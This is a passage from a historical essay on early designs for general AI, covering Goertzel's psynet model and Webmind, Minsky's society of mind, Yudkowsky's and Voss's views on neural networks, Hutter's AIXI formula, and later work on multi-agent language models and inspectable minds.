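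Goertzel took part of this from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who proposed a single law of mind, that ideas spread and affect related ideas, losing intensity but becoming more general as they do so. Goertzel read the law as describing a memory network in which each idea constantly acts on its neighbours.

The rest came from complex-systems theory, the study of how large numbers of interacting parts produce order. Three of its ideas matter here:

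- **Self-organization** is the appearance of order without a central plan, as when birds form a flock.
- **An attractor** is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system settles into from many starting points.
- **A self-producing network** is one whose parts make each other. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the idea in the 1970s to define a living cell, which makes the molecules that make the cell.

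A toy network shows how the three fit together. Suppose every actor lasts for one step. Actor A makes a B, B makes a C, and C makes an A, while D makes an E, which makes nothing. A network that starts with A, B, C and D contains A, B, C and E after one step, and only A, B and C from the second step on. A, B and C survive because each is made by another of them, although no rule specifies that they should survive.

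For Goertzel, thoughts and feelings are groups of actors that persist through self-production. Some beliefs seem to fit this idea. For example, a conspiracy theorist may doubt the newspapers because he thinks they belong to the plot, and believe in the plot because the newspapers deny it. But these beliefs persist whether or not they are true, so self-production can't explain why a mind would usually be right. Goertzel added that the groups must be useful to the system's goals, and the explanation depends mostly on this condition.

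Goertzel expected the whole network to settle into a structure he called the dual network. It combines a web of associations, in which "cat" leads to "mouse" and "fur", with a hierarchy, in which "cat" falls under "animal" and more general actors help control more specific ones. He compared the result to a library catalogue that keeps rearranging itself. The web and the hierarchy have to match, because a category is useful only if its members are closely associated. He thought this balance would be hard to engineer and had to evolve as an attractor.

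Limited memory also shapes the model. A mind forgets most of the birds it has seen, so it can't check them all to learn whether birds can fall. It has to reason that birds fly, that flying things can fall, and so that birds can fall. Short-term memory has to be small because it examines every combination of recent items, and N items have 2ᴺ subsets. Seven items have 128, but twenty have more than a million.

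Goertzel and colleagues admitted that the psynet model was a conceptual framework rather than a rigorous scientific theory, and that it was compatible with a vast number of possible AI systems. Any one program could therefore provide only limited evidence about the model, because a successful program might owe little to it and a failure could always be blamed on the implementation.

### What Goertzel kept from Minsky

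Goertzel credited Minsky and the biologist Gerald Edelman with looking for the mind at the right scale, in processes larger than a neuron but smaller than a logical rule. He chose the same scale for Webmind and thought of each of its nodes as equivalent to a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons.

Goertzel made two complaints about Minsky's theory. The first was that Minsky didn't think the self-organization of the whole population of agents mattered. Goertzel expected intelligence to lie mostly in patterns across the network, so he thought this left out the source of the mind's unity. The second was that a mind "is not a society", because it is much more focused than one. He thought a mind needs some overall control, such as the brain gets from hormones and from the older regions that govern basic drives.

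The second complaint applies more to Minsky's title than to his theory. Builder sits in something like a bureaucracy, and the theory also includes managers and B-brains. Singh warns against taking the comparison with human communities too literally, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are highly specialized. The first complaint is right about a real difference, since Minsky wanted to know which agents turn on which others and would not have accepted "the network organizes itself" as an answer.

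The two men also disagreed about communication. Minsky thought that different parts of the brain represent things differently and have no common code, so most pairs of agents can't communicate. In his account, a K-line turns on other agents without needing to translate a message. Goertzel made every part of Webmind use the same kind of network.

### How the theory became software

By 2001 Webmind's design had four general kinds of actor:

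| Actor | What it does |
|---|---|
| Node | Stands for a whole thing, such as a text, a concept, a series of numbers or a procedure |
| Link | Records a relationship between nodes or between other links, such as similarity, logical implication or cause |
| Stimulus | Spreads attention from one node or link to another |
| Wanderer | Moves among the nodes and builds new links between them |

Programmers specialized these into about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. A link usually has two numbers, its strength and the system's confidence in that strength, much like the two numbers in Wang's NARS. The system's formal language, KNOW, expresses "John gives the book to Mary" like this:

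```
[give John Mary book1 (1.0 0.9)]
```

All the system's modules worked on this one network, so reasoning could use a category that another module had just formed. Evolutionary learning could produce new procedures from old ones, and logical inference could help to judge them. Every node also had an importance value, based on its activity and recent usefulness, that determined its share of computing time.

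Some of the control was central. A Homeostatic Controller adjusted the system's settings, much as hormones regulate the body, and an Attention Broker chose between large tasks. The programmers had concluded that about 80 percent of mental processes did not need the full, freely mixing network. They planned to move these to separate, more efficient programs called MindServers and keep the network for the remaining processes, which Goertzel considered the smartest.

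These changes continued the move towards specialists that the team began in 1998, and brought the design closer to Minsky's. Goertzel wrote that a mind with limited computing power and no specialists would be "equally stupid in all areas".

### A question and an answer

*The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) and the manuscript of the same spring describe how Webmind processes a text and a question, but neither includes a sample run. As an invented example of how the stages fit together, suppose Webmind receives a news report that begins "Fuel prices rose", and a user later asks why airline shares are falling.

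1. The system creates a node for the report and links it to nodes for its words. Fast, shallow processes do this for every text.
2. If the report seems important, slower "reading actors" analyze its grammar and build nodes for what it says, in this case an increase in the price of fuel.
3. "Rose" could also be a flower. Short-term memory holds recent items together, and "prices" favours the verb.
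4. Wanderers and reasoning processes connect the new information with old. If the network already contains links from fuel prices to airlines' costs and from costs to profits, the system may add a weaker link from fuel prices to profits.
5. The user's question gets a node of its own, which sends out actors to link it to related nodes, including "airlines".
6. Activity spreads from the question. If "airlines" has an activity of 1, a link of weight 0.6 passes 0.6 to "fuel prices", and one of weight 0.5 passes 0.5 to "pilots' strike".
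7. After a set time, the system collects the most active nodes and returns them as the answer.

Webmind also had to separate this activity from that of other questions and of its own background thinking. The company said its proprietary method could keep hundreds or thousands of trains of thought apart, but Goertzel did not describe how it worked. He did say that the system could learn from the exchange, either from the user's rating of the answer or by counting how often the user had to rephrase the question.

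Steps 6 and 7 would find relevant topics more easily than explanations. "Fuel prices" gets a high score because it has strong links to airlines, and a node for airline food might too. To give a reason, the system would need the links that reasoning built in step 4 and the ability to put them into English, which was still to be developed.

### What had worked by 2001

Version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together, had billions of links and, according to Goertzel and colleagues, was very good at identifying relationships between words and concepts. Because it ran slowly, it exported these relationships as rules for lighter programs that searched or sorted documents.

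Other results favoured simpler methods. An early version found correlations between news and financial markets in 1998, but the team then built a smaller system for the job, without most of the engine. It did the same for sorting messages from financial discussion boards, where simpler techniques worked reasonably well and were easier to tune.

Language was the biggest difficulty. The program couldn't learn it adequately from raw text, so the team taught it rules drawn from sentences that linguists had already analyzed. The team didn't consider this a full solution, so they designed Baby Webmind, a simple world of files and directories in which people could chat with the program and reward or punish it. Learning new procedures was even harder and needed far more computing power than a few dozen good PCs could supply. The company planned to spread this work across computers on the internet.

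The central claim was that the modules would be much more intelligent together than apart. Goertzel thought this gain would far outweigh the inefficiency of making them share one network. But he reported that the system was so slow that the team had not been able to test all its processes in realistic situations, "or in interesting combinations", so the claim was still a prediction. Testing it would have meant giving the same task to the modules separately, to a simple pipeline of them, and to the whole network.

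In reply to critics who thought the system had too many settings to tune, Goertzel said that settings chosen for a module on its own were usually at least acceptable when it ran with the others. This is slight evidence against the modules having strongly changed one another's behaviour, because if they had, their best settings should have changed too.

### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Yudkowsky, who did not expect a mind's higher levels to emerge by themselves, attacked the word "emergence" in a 2007 essay. He argued that calling intelligence an emergent product of neurons adds nothing to calling it a product of neurons, because "emergent" leads to no new prediction and could be replaced with "magical". Nearly everything larger than a fundamental particle emerges from something, so the label doesn't distinguish minds from other things. He had no objection to saying that one thing arises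 from another if the speaker can describe how.

Minsky had made a similar complaint in 1986. He thought that words like "holistic" and "gestalt" mostly make people less aware of their own ignorance. His example was a box that holds a mouse. No single board can hold the mouse, but each board blocks it in one direction, and together they block every direction. A careless thinker might instead give the box a mysterious holistic property. Minsky did ask how intelligence could "emerge" from things without it, but he wanted an explanation of the same kind, based on what the parts do together.

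Goertzel's best defence of emergence dates from 2001, six years before Yudkowsky's essay. He borrowed the idea of a metasystem transition, the point at which a whole comes to dominate its parts, from the computer scientist Valentin Turchin. Goertzel denied that this contradicts ordinary scientific explanation. With enough time and patience, someone could explain a human body cell by cell, but describing it as a body is much easier. In a puddle full of single-celled animals, by contrast, the individual cells explain nearly everything of interest. On this view, emergence depends on which level gives the shorter explanation.

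This answers one of Yudkowsky's objections, because the puddle is not emergent by this standard, so the word does distinguish between things. Goertzel's books go further and define the emergence between two things as the patterns found in their combination but in neither one alone. For example, suppose two files each contain the same 1,000 random digits. Neither file can be shortened, but the pair can be stored as one copy of the digits and an instruction to repeat them.

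Under this definition, two copies of random noise have a great deal of emergent pattern but no intelligence, so a builder who aims at emergence still doesn't know which kind to aim for. Goertzel thought the modules would become a mind once they shared one network, but he had no equivalent of Minsky's account of the boards. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore fair when "emergence" is used in place of a missing part of a design, though it doesn't show that a network like Webmind couldn't become intelligent.

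### Three minds made of parts

Minsky, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all thought that intelligence needs many specialized parts, but they had different parts in mind.

| | Minsky's society | Goertzel's network | Yudkowsky's supersystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical part | A mindless agent that does one small job | An actor that changes or creates other actors | A large subsystem, such as a sensory modality |
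| How parts cooperate | They turn each other on, mostly without a shared language | They work on the same nodes and links | Each supplies something the others need, as organs do |
| Source of unity | Managers, and habits of cooperation that the mind has learned | Attractors across the network, with some central control | A design that makes the parts fit at every level |
| Source of new parts | Learning, with earlier stages teaching later ones | New patterns, and the deletion of useless actors | Programmers at first, then the AI itself |

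Each of them would therefore explain a failure differently. If Webmind disappointed, Goertzel could add computing power, adjust the settings or give it more experience, and wait for the right patterns to form. Yudkowsky would suspect a missing organ, and Minsky might look for a missing manager or method. Goertzel's explanation is the hardest to disprove, because he can always say the network was too small. He had already reached this conclusion after his 1994 Haskell program failed. He may have been right then, but the explanation becomes less convincing each time he repeats it without a clear improvement.

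Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when an AI should begin to change itself. Goertzel understood Yudkowsky to want self-modification early, as a route to the first fairly intelligent AI. Goertzel thought that an AI should first learn to hold a conversation and to program, because a mind that works with limited computing power is a large and complicated program, and understanding such a program well enough to improve it is very hard.

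### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel continued the work after the company failed, first in a system called Novamente, which he designed with Cassio Pennachin, Webmind's chief software architect. In 2008 he and others founded OpenCog, an open-source project that reused many of the same ideas, including a shared network of nodes and links, now called the AtomSpace, and separate programs for uncertain reasoning, evolutionary learning and attention. One early application was a virtual dog that learned tricks, such as fetching, by imitating its teacher.

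In 2001 Goertzel thought that economic models did not entirely suit a mind because they leave too much to the individual agents, but OpenCog later used one to manage attention. Its nodes and links earned wages in artificial money when they proved useful and paid rent for their place in memory, while the system controlled the total amount in circulation. This design kept the central control he had wanted but left the details to trade.

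He also made the claim about emergence more specific, under the name "cognitive synergy". Each method of learning or reasoning tends to get stuck because it has too many possibilities to search, and synergy means that another method can help it continue. For instance, a reasoning program with a million possible next steps might use the attention system to find the ones that concern currently important things. This is much closer to Minsky's explanation of the box, because it explains what each part contributes. Researchers can also test it by turning off one method and measuring how much slower the others become.

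The current version, OpenCog Hyperon, is a complete rewrite that Goertzel and many colleagues described in 2023. Programs in its language, MeTTa, are part of the network, so other programs can inspect and rewrite them. This brings the software closer to the original psynet picture of actors that transform actors. Goertzel argued in the same year that language models would not become general AI by themselves but could be useful components of it. None of his systems is known to have shown the general intelligence that he first forecast for the early 2000s.

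### Societies of language models

Minsky's phrase "society of mind" became popular again once language models could exchange messages. In 2023 Mingchen Zhuge, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues combined up to 129 models into "natural language-based societies of mind". That year Yilun Du and colleagues had three copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The share of correct answers on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 67 to 82 percent.

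These groups resemble committees more than Minsky's society. Unlike Builder's agents, their members share a language, and each could attempt the whole question alone. The main idea they borrow from Minsky is that several viewpoints are better than one.

Later tests only partly support that idea. In 2025 Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine sets of problems. The debates often did no better than asking one model several times and taking its most common answer, even when they used more computation. Debates between different models did better than debates between copies of one model. Minsky would probably have expected this, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

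Also in 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents. On a financial task that agents could divide among themselves, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Mistakes also spread much further among agents that worked independently than among those with a coordinator. These results fit Goertzel's view that a mind needs more control than a society, although the teams were made up of whole models rather than parts of one mind.

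In January 2026, Junsol Kim and colleagues looked inside single models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1. This reasoning often reads like a conversation, with questions and answers, objections, and changes of viewpoint, more so than the output of ordinary models. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with surprise in conversation, one model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle roughly doubled. In a separate experiment, these conversational patterns increased even though the researchers rewarded models only for reasoning accuracy.

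This comes closest to what Goertzel meant by emergence, because nobody designed the voices or told the models to argue. But all the voices come from one network that learned from human writing, which is full of arguments. The voices may be a style of reasoning that catches mistakes rather than separate agents.

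## Neural networks and statistical learning at the margin

Language models are neural networks, but none of the designers of 1998–2002 planned to build a mind mainly by training a neural network. Yudkowsky wanted to use them for small jobs inside a designed mind, and Goertzel ran statistical methods alongside logic. Peter Voss built his whole system around learned patterns but rejected the usual way of training networks. Marcus Hutter did not draw on the brain and derived intelligence from a formula.

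### Pattern-catchers

The contents list that Yudkowsky posted on 7 September 1998 had no section on neural networks. Three days later he told the mailing list that he had added one, "Pattern-catchers: Neural networks and evolutionary programming". A pattern-catcher learns from examples a regularity that nobody knows how to program.

Yudkowsky regarded neural networks as a last resort. Joe Jenkins, another member of the list, asked why a mind evolved in a computer would be easier to untangle than a brain. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't be, and that this was why he advised against networks. He wanted somebody to work out what the brain does and then program it deliberately.

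Emmanuel Charpentier took the opposite side in the same debate, arguing that an AI would have to be a network of associations because brains are. Yudkowsky answered that flatworm brains are neural nets and that human brains use "more powerful principles". The next day he explained that neurons may matter to thought only as silicon matters to a spreadsheet, by supplying the processing power for a program. He suspected, for example, that the cerebellum assembles sets of constraints, which no neural network he knew of could do.

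Charpentier conceded that existing networks were only pattern-catchers, but thought that with many more layers they could do almost anything. Yudkowsky replied that his home computer could simulate a network too, and that what a machine can simulate shows little about how a mind works. That is right, but it overlooks that training might find a program nobody has written, whereas a person has to write a spreadsheet. In 1998 neither man had evidence about whether training could find anything like a mind.

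Yudkowsky expected programmers to deliberately build in memory, abstract thought and reasoning about oneself, and he estimated that 80 percent of the challenge lay in the core architecture.

### Generic and general

By 2002 Yudkowsky stated his doubts more sharply, calling neural networks and evolutionary methods generically intelligent but not generally intelligent. The same training procedure can produce one network that reads handwriting and another that plays backgammon, but the handwriting network can't play backgammon, and neither can decide to learn a third skill. He also mocked the old claim that neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He thought they had an earthworm's at most, and that even this comparison was wrong because real neurons are so complicated.

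He attached a condition to the word "generic". A network can learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". That is, small changes must bring small improvements, and the computer must be fast enough for training to follow them. Networks can therefore learn more problems as computers improve. He did not consider what would happen if the single problem were so broad that solving it required many other abilities, as predicting the next word of any text does.

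### Why code breaks and networks bend

Yudkowsky's best argument for networks was that they tolerate small errors. He called hand-written code "crystalline" because it consists of long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. If a program stores the number 1,000 in binary, as 1111101000, and the first digit flips to 0, the number becomes 488. If the flipped digit belongs to an instruction, the program will often crash. In a network, many units carry overlapping information. If a hundred units have equal votes on whether a picture shows a 5, and one votes at random, the total changes by at most one percent.

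This tolerance allows networks to learn. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a network, in whatever direction reduces its errors. If nearly every small change ruined the system, as most edits ruined Eurisko's page-long heuristics, training would have no direction to follow.

Yudkowsky thought evolution explained why organisms tolerate errors better than code does. Every evolutionary success begins as a copying error or a new combination of genes, so surviving designs tolerate such changes. Programmers start from a goal and work down to code, and the finished code has no history of surviving alterations. Programmers' thoughts are more resilient than their code, since a slightly distracted programmer usually writes only slightly worse code. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to learn its concepts from messy experience so that they would cope with messy data. He expected that programmers would have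 to deliberately design error tolerance into the code itself.

He did not conclude that the AI should be a network, because ordinary computers have their own advantages, such as exact copying and running hundreds of millions of steps in sequence. His example was memory. The brain may recall things by comparing the present scene with every stored memory at once. A programmer could imitate this by brute force, or could invent a method that suits fast serial hardware, such as "fuzzy hashing", which would file similar memories in the same place. Language models use something close to brute force on a smaller scale, in a part of the network called attention, which typically compares each new word with all the earlier words in the text.

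Later evidence supports his point, with exceptions. Engineers routinely round a language model's weights from 16 bits to 4 and lose little accuracy. But in 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight, out of billions, could leave a model unable to produce sensible text. Networks also handle random noise much better than deliberate interference. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed pictures so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and networks that had recognized the originals misclassified the altered versions.

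### Voss's direct path

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, relied on learned patterns more than the other designers did. He aimed first for roughly an animal's ability to learn and left language and logic for later. He thought these abilities would need only elaborations of the same pattern processing.

His program received data through virtual senses, which he called probes. It turned each input into a list of numbers, one for each feature, and then worked as follows:

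1. It compared the new pattern with the patterns it had already stored.
2. If the new pattern was close enough to a stored one, it merged the two, which Voss called "nudging". Otherwise it stored a new pattern.
3. It linked patterns that occurred together or in sequence, so that seeing one made the others easier to recognize.
4. It deleted patterns that turned out not to matter.

Suppose the program has stored the pattern (0.50, 0.20) and merges anything within a distance of 0.10. An input of (0.54, 0.22) is about 0.04 away, so the program merges it with the stored pattern. An input of (0.90, 0.80) is too far away, so the program stores it as a new pattern. The program can therefore learn from a single example and keep what it has already learned. Voss took the idea of a growing network from Bernd Fritzke's Growing Neural Gas (1995), which adds units where the existing ones fit the data worst.

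Voss mainly criticized back-propagation, the standard way to train a network. It compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Voss considered it powerful but badly suited to learning one thing after another. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had shown how serious this problem could be by training a network on sums with a one in them, then on sums with a two. After the second round, the network could no longer do the first set. Most language models still have fixed weights once training ends, so Voss identified a real weakness.

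Voss proposed three tests in simple virtual worlds. The program would watch a building, learn what was normal, and raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar; learn the names of at least a hundred objects from a trainer; and explore a maze, learning which objects helped it. Voss admitted that other programs had done all these things, but said that his would do them without being programmed for each task. He reported that a prototype on one ordinary PC could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features, but he gave no scores for the tests. He also gave no evidence for his boldest claim, that language and logic would develop from the same mechanisms.

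### The mixture inside Goertzel's systems

Goertzel used learned statistics more widely than Yudkowsky but gave them less control than Voss did. Webmind's spreading activity worked somewhat like a neural network, and several of its modules learned from data. The table of contents in Goertzel and Pennachin shows that its successor, Novamente, kept this mixture, with sections on probabilistic inference, pattern mining and procedure learning.

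Novamente used the Bayesian optimization algorithm, a statistical relative of the genetic algorithm. It estimates which features of good candidates tend to occur together and generates new candidates from those estimates, whereas a genetic algorithm recombines good candidates at random. If good solutions nearly always have both features A and B, the Bayesian algorithm will rarely separate them.

Voss and Shane Legg, who wrote part of Voss's paper with him, granted that Novamente's internal states were easier to understand than a pure network's. But they thought the meanings in its reasoning rules had been put there by the programmers rather than learned from experience. Legg had worked at Webmind, and he later wrote his doctoral thesis on Hutter's theory and helped found DeepMind, so he links three of these projects to the later success of neural networks.

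### Intelligence as a formula

In April 2000, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defined what he argued was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The agent, now known as AIXI, acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k. The last cycle is m. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

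```
a_k = argmax   SUM    ...  max   SUM    [r_k + ... + r_m]   SUM   2^(-length(q))
        a_k  o_k,r_k       a_m  o_m,r_m                      q
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- Each q is a computer program that might be the agent's world. The last sum includes every program that, given the agent's actions, would produce exactly the observations and rewards in question, both past and imagined.
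- Each program has the weight 2 to the power of minus its length in binary digits, so short programs count for much more than long ones.
- The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end.
- The remaining sums average over everything that might happen, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose its best action at that point. "Argmax" selects the action for the present cycle that leads to the highest total.

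Suppose AIXI looks only one step ahead and only two programs fit its experience. The first is 10 bits long, and in it the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. The second is 12 bits long and has the rewards reversed. The first program has four times the weight of the second (1/1,024 against 1/4,096), so AIXI pulls the left lever. If it gets nothing, the first program no longer fits, and AIXI switches to the right lever.

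Hutter's theory takes its method of prediction from Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s and its planning from standard decision theory. Hutter took nothing from research on how people think, although learning from rewards is an old idea in behaviourist psychology. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) expected models of human intelligence to be messy, but thought that ideal rational behaviour could have a simple definition. He pointed out that the short rule z → z² + c produces endlessly detailed fractals. Yudkowsky, who warned about physics envy, might have objected to Hutter's suggestion that the theory's status was like that of superstring theory.

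Hutter and Yudkowsky could both be right, since a goal can have a short definition even if every practical way to reach it is complicated. AIXI is uncomputable because no computer can check every possible program. Hutter's limited version runs all programs up to a chosen length for a fixed time in each cycle. If that length is 100 binary digits, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to run. A real machine needs shortcuts, and Yudkowsky's many specialized parts can be seen as a proposal for those shortcuts. Goertzel and Pennachin described Hutter's work as a formal statement of the goal rather than a practical approach to it.

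A 2011 approximation of AIXI by Joel Veness and colleagues learned noughts and crosses, a version of Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote that this silenced the criticism that his theory was only a theory. It showed that the theory could guide a program, but only on small games. Yudkowsky later objected, more fundamentally, that the formula places the agent outside its world, so AIXI can't understand that an anvil dropped on its hardware would destroy it.

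### Why networks looked weak

The published results gave the designers good reason to doubt neural networks. One of the best networks of 1998, LeNet-5, by Yann LeCun and colleagues, recognized handwritten digits with an error rate below one percent. It had about 60,000 weights and took two or three days to train on one processor. But support vector machines soon did about as well with a mathematically simpler method.

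Networks with many layers were hard to train. The units of the time typically multiplied the error signal by at most a quarter as it passed back through each layer. If the weights did nothing to offset this, the signal would shrink to less than a millionth of its size after ten layers, and the early layers would barely learn.

Language was harder still. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues presented a neural language model in 2000. In the full version, published in 2003, training on 14 million words of news took three weeks on 40 processors. The model beat the best methods based on counting words by about 8 percent on a standard measure of prediction.

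In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained several methods to choose between words that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". They used up to a billion words of text, about a thousand times more than usual. Every method kept improving as the text grew, and the extra text mattered more than the choice of method. This suggested that learning could work better than small experiments had indicated, though it wasn't enough to predict GPT-4.

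The designers described the networks of their day fairly but were wrong about how far the approach could go. Markose (2025) gives the usual explanation for what changed: fast graphics processors and vast labelled datasets. Yudkowsky's complaint that a network is hard to untangle did not depend on the network being weak. Whether people can learn to understand how trained networks work is a separate question.

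### What training found

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network with 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, on 1.2 million photographs. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Larger networks then spread to speech, translation and games.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) is the clearest test of the distinction between generic and general. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but given a few examples of a task, it could often do the next one without any change to its weights. In one test, it correctly answered all the two-digit additions and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. Fewer than one percent of the three-digit sums that researchers looked for appeared in its training text, so it had not simply stored a table like the one in Yudkowsky's "Artificial Addition". But it often failed to carry a one, and it got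 most five-digit sums wrong. It had learned only part of a method that programmers could have written exactly in a few lines. Later models do far better.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that this pattern runs through seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, and then general methods that use more computing power overtake those systems. Today's most capable systems fit his account. People choose the network's layout, the data and the training goal, but they do not design the parts that do the reasoning.

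### What the designers said afterwards

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone. It used a single network and a search through possible moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. It played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, which suggested to him that architecture mattered more than accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that one more did not bring human-level AI much closer.

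AlphaGo Zero counts against Lenat's view that progress depends on collecting knowledge, at least for a game whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly. It is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because its architecture was simple and its success came mostly from a tool of the kind he had called generic.

He later conceded much of this. In a written discussion published in 2021, he said systems like GPT-3 had simpler architectures, and generalized more, than he had argued for in the debate. He argued that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than he had been. That is fair on the question of how much collected knowledge matters, but it leaves out his 2002 argument that intelligence needs a complex design. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to get.

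Hutter had the fewest claims to retract. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper, led by Grégoire Delétang, showing that a language model can serve as a compressor, because anything that predicts data well can also be used to store it in less space. The model was trained mainly on text, but it compressed images and speech better than standard formats made for them. This fits Hutter's view that prediction is central to intelligence, although language models don't choose actions by his formula.

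Goertzel and Voss remained critics. Goertzel argued in 2015 that networks made mistakes on subtly altered pictures because their internal representations did not break a scene into meaningful parts, which would also make the networks hard to combine with other components of a mind. Voss and Mladjan Jovanovic argued in 2023 that statistical systems would not become general AI because they can't learn continually in real time, the same complaint Voss had made in 2002.

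### The case for design now

Some defenders of designed architecture, such as Bui (2025) in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argue that general AI can't emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale. Bui describes these networks as static function approximators, a "sophisticated sponge". "Static" fairly describes fixed weights, but a fixed function that reads its own earlier output can carry out long computations. Bui also draws on an argument from Gödel's theorem, which concerns the limits of formal proof. Hutter answered this type of argument in 2012 by pointing out that neither people nor machines have to be infallible reasoners.

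Gary Marcus made a more practical case in July 2025. He argued that leading models had improved partly by using hand-written software, such as programs that run code, and that this vindicated combining networks with symbols. xAI had reported that its Grok 4 model scored about 25 percent on a very hard exam without tools and about 39 percent with them. This gain supports a weaker claim than the one the designers made around 2000, because people wrote the tools but a trained network decides when to use them and what to do with the results.

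LeCun's proposal is closer to the old designs. In a 2022 paper he divided an intelligent agent into six modules, including perception, short-term memory and a model of the world that predicts the results of actions. Late in 2025 he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company to develop such world models. Most of his modules are networks that learn, but programmers would hard-wire the agent's basic drives.

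## The expectation of a modular and inspectable mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky advised against neural networks, partly because he thought people couldn't work out how one functions. He wanted somebody to design the mind instead, and it is natural to assume that the makers of a designed mind can see how it works. That assumption combines the claims that the mind consists of distinct parts, that people can read those parts, and that the AI itself can read and change them.

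A system can fit one of these claims without the others. Deep Blue's programmers knew what its rules for judging chess positions meant, but the program couldn't examine or rewrite them. Eurisko could edit almost all of its heuristics, yet Lenat at first couldn't tell why one of them, H59, had such a high rating. People may have many specialized mental mechanisms, but they can't observe them. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002, people remember a birthday party but have no memory of the hippocampus storing it.

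### Opaque to the AI

In the 2002 chapter, "opacity" means that the AI itself can't work on knowledge that a programmer wrote. People now use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a neural network opaque when its makers can't tell how it works.

Suppose a programmer tells an AI to report any month in which a firm's income falls by more than a quarter. The programmer knows that a quarter is only a round number that seemed sensible. The AI can apply the rule, but it has no record of what the limit is for, so it can't work out when a different limit would be better.

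Removing this kind of opacity doesn't make the mind easier for people to read. It may make it harder, because an AI that understands the rule can start to replace it with something the rule's author never wrote.

### Which ideas supported which claim

The claim about distinct parts has the best-documented source, because Yudkowsky named the work of Tooby and Cosmides as the framework for his 2002 chapter. The debt to vision research is narrower, since his analogy between the codic cortex and the visual cortex covers only the layers within a single sense. Marr's stages may also have encouraged him to arrange a whole mind in layers, but that is an inference.

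Neither the evolutionary argument for modularity nor Marr's theory of vision implies that people could understand the mind's parts by inspecting them. Natural selection does not favor mechanisms for being easy to understand. Marr's theory gives more reason to expect inspectable parts, because each of its stages has a definite meaning, but only someone who knows the theory can tell what a zero-crossing means.

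Lenat's Eurisko supports the claim that an AI can read and change its own parts, and Yudkowsky makes this connection himself. He wanted the first version of his own system to be able to work on itself at least as much as Eurisko could, and in 2002 he still admired Eurisko's "self-modifying decomposable heuristics", rules that came in separate pieces. People could also read most of those rules. This may have led Yudkowsky to expect readable parts, but that is an inference, and Lenat had divided the code into small pieces to help the program edit it, not to help people read it.

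Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from his modules working together. He admitted in 2001 that such a system is hard to debug, because each part gets most of its meaning from its interaction with the others. He had also found that the best way to build an ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. So even a module with clear boundaries may be misleading when studied alone.

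Webmind contained items that people could read, such as a link from "fuel prices" to "airlines" with a strength of 0.6, but no single link showed why the whole network returned a particular answer. Goertzel's remedy was to have the system report on its own state and write down its conclusions, either in its formal language or in simple English. That would be convenient, but anyone checking the system would have to rely on its own account.

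### Chrystalyn and the cash-flow program

*The Plan to Singularity* gives the clearest picture of a readable AI. In it, Yudkowsky planned an early version of his Aicore architecture called Chrystalyn, a play on "crystalline", his word for hand-written code. A programmer would write small functions that each detected one kind of fact, and people would immediately understand what each function meant.

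He didn't work out the application in detail, so the following figures are invented. They show four months of a firm's accounts, in thousands of dollars, with the notes that such functions might attach.

| Month | Money in | Money out | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 80 | Surplus of 20 |
| February | 100 | 82 | Surplus of 18 |
| March | 60 | 81 | Shortfall of 21; income down 40 percent |
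| April | 140 | 80 | Surplus of 60; income as far above normal as March was below it |

The programmer also gives each function a standard label, such as "sudden change" or "balances an earlier change". These labels connect the notes to the general parts of the AI. The part that looks for causes might search for one event that explains both unusual months, and suggest that a customer who owed 40 paid a month late. The part that handles goals might store the fact that the firm has to pay wages every month, and so give the March shortfall a high priority.

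If the programmer thinks the explanation is wrong, she can trace it back to the two notes, then to the functions that wrote them, and then to the figures. Perhaps the business is seasonal and always has a poor March. She can find the function that doesn't adjust for this and rewrite it, and she can predict the effect of the change because the function does only one thing.

The program's weakness is that it detects only what somebody thought of in advance. If a customer pays three days later each month, income never falls suddenly, so none of these functions responds.

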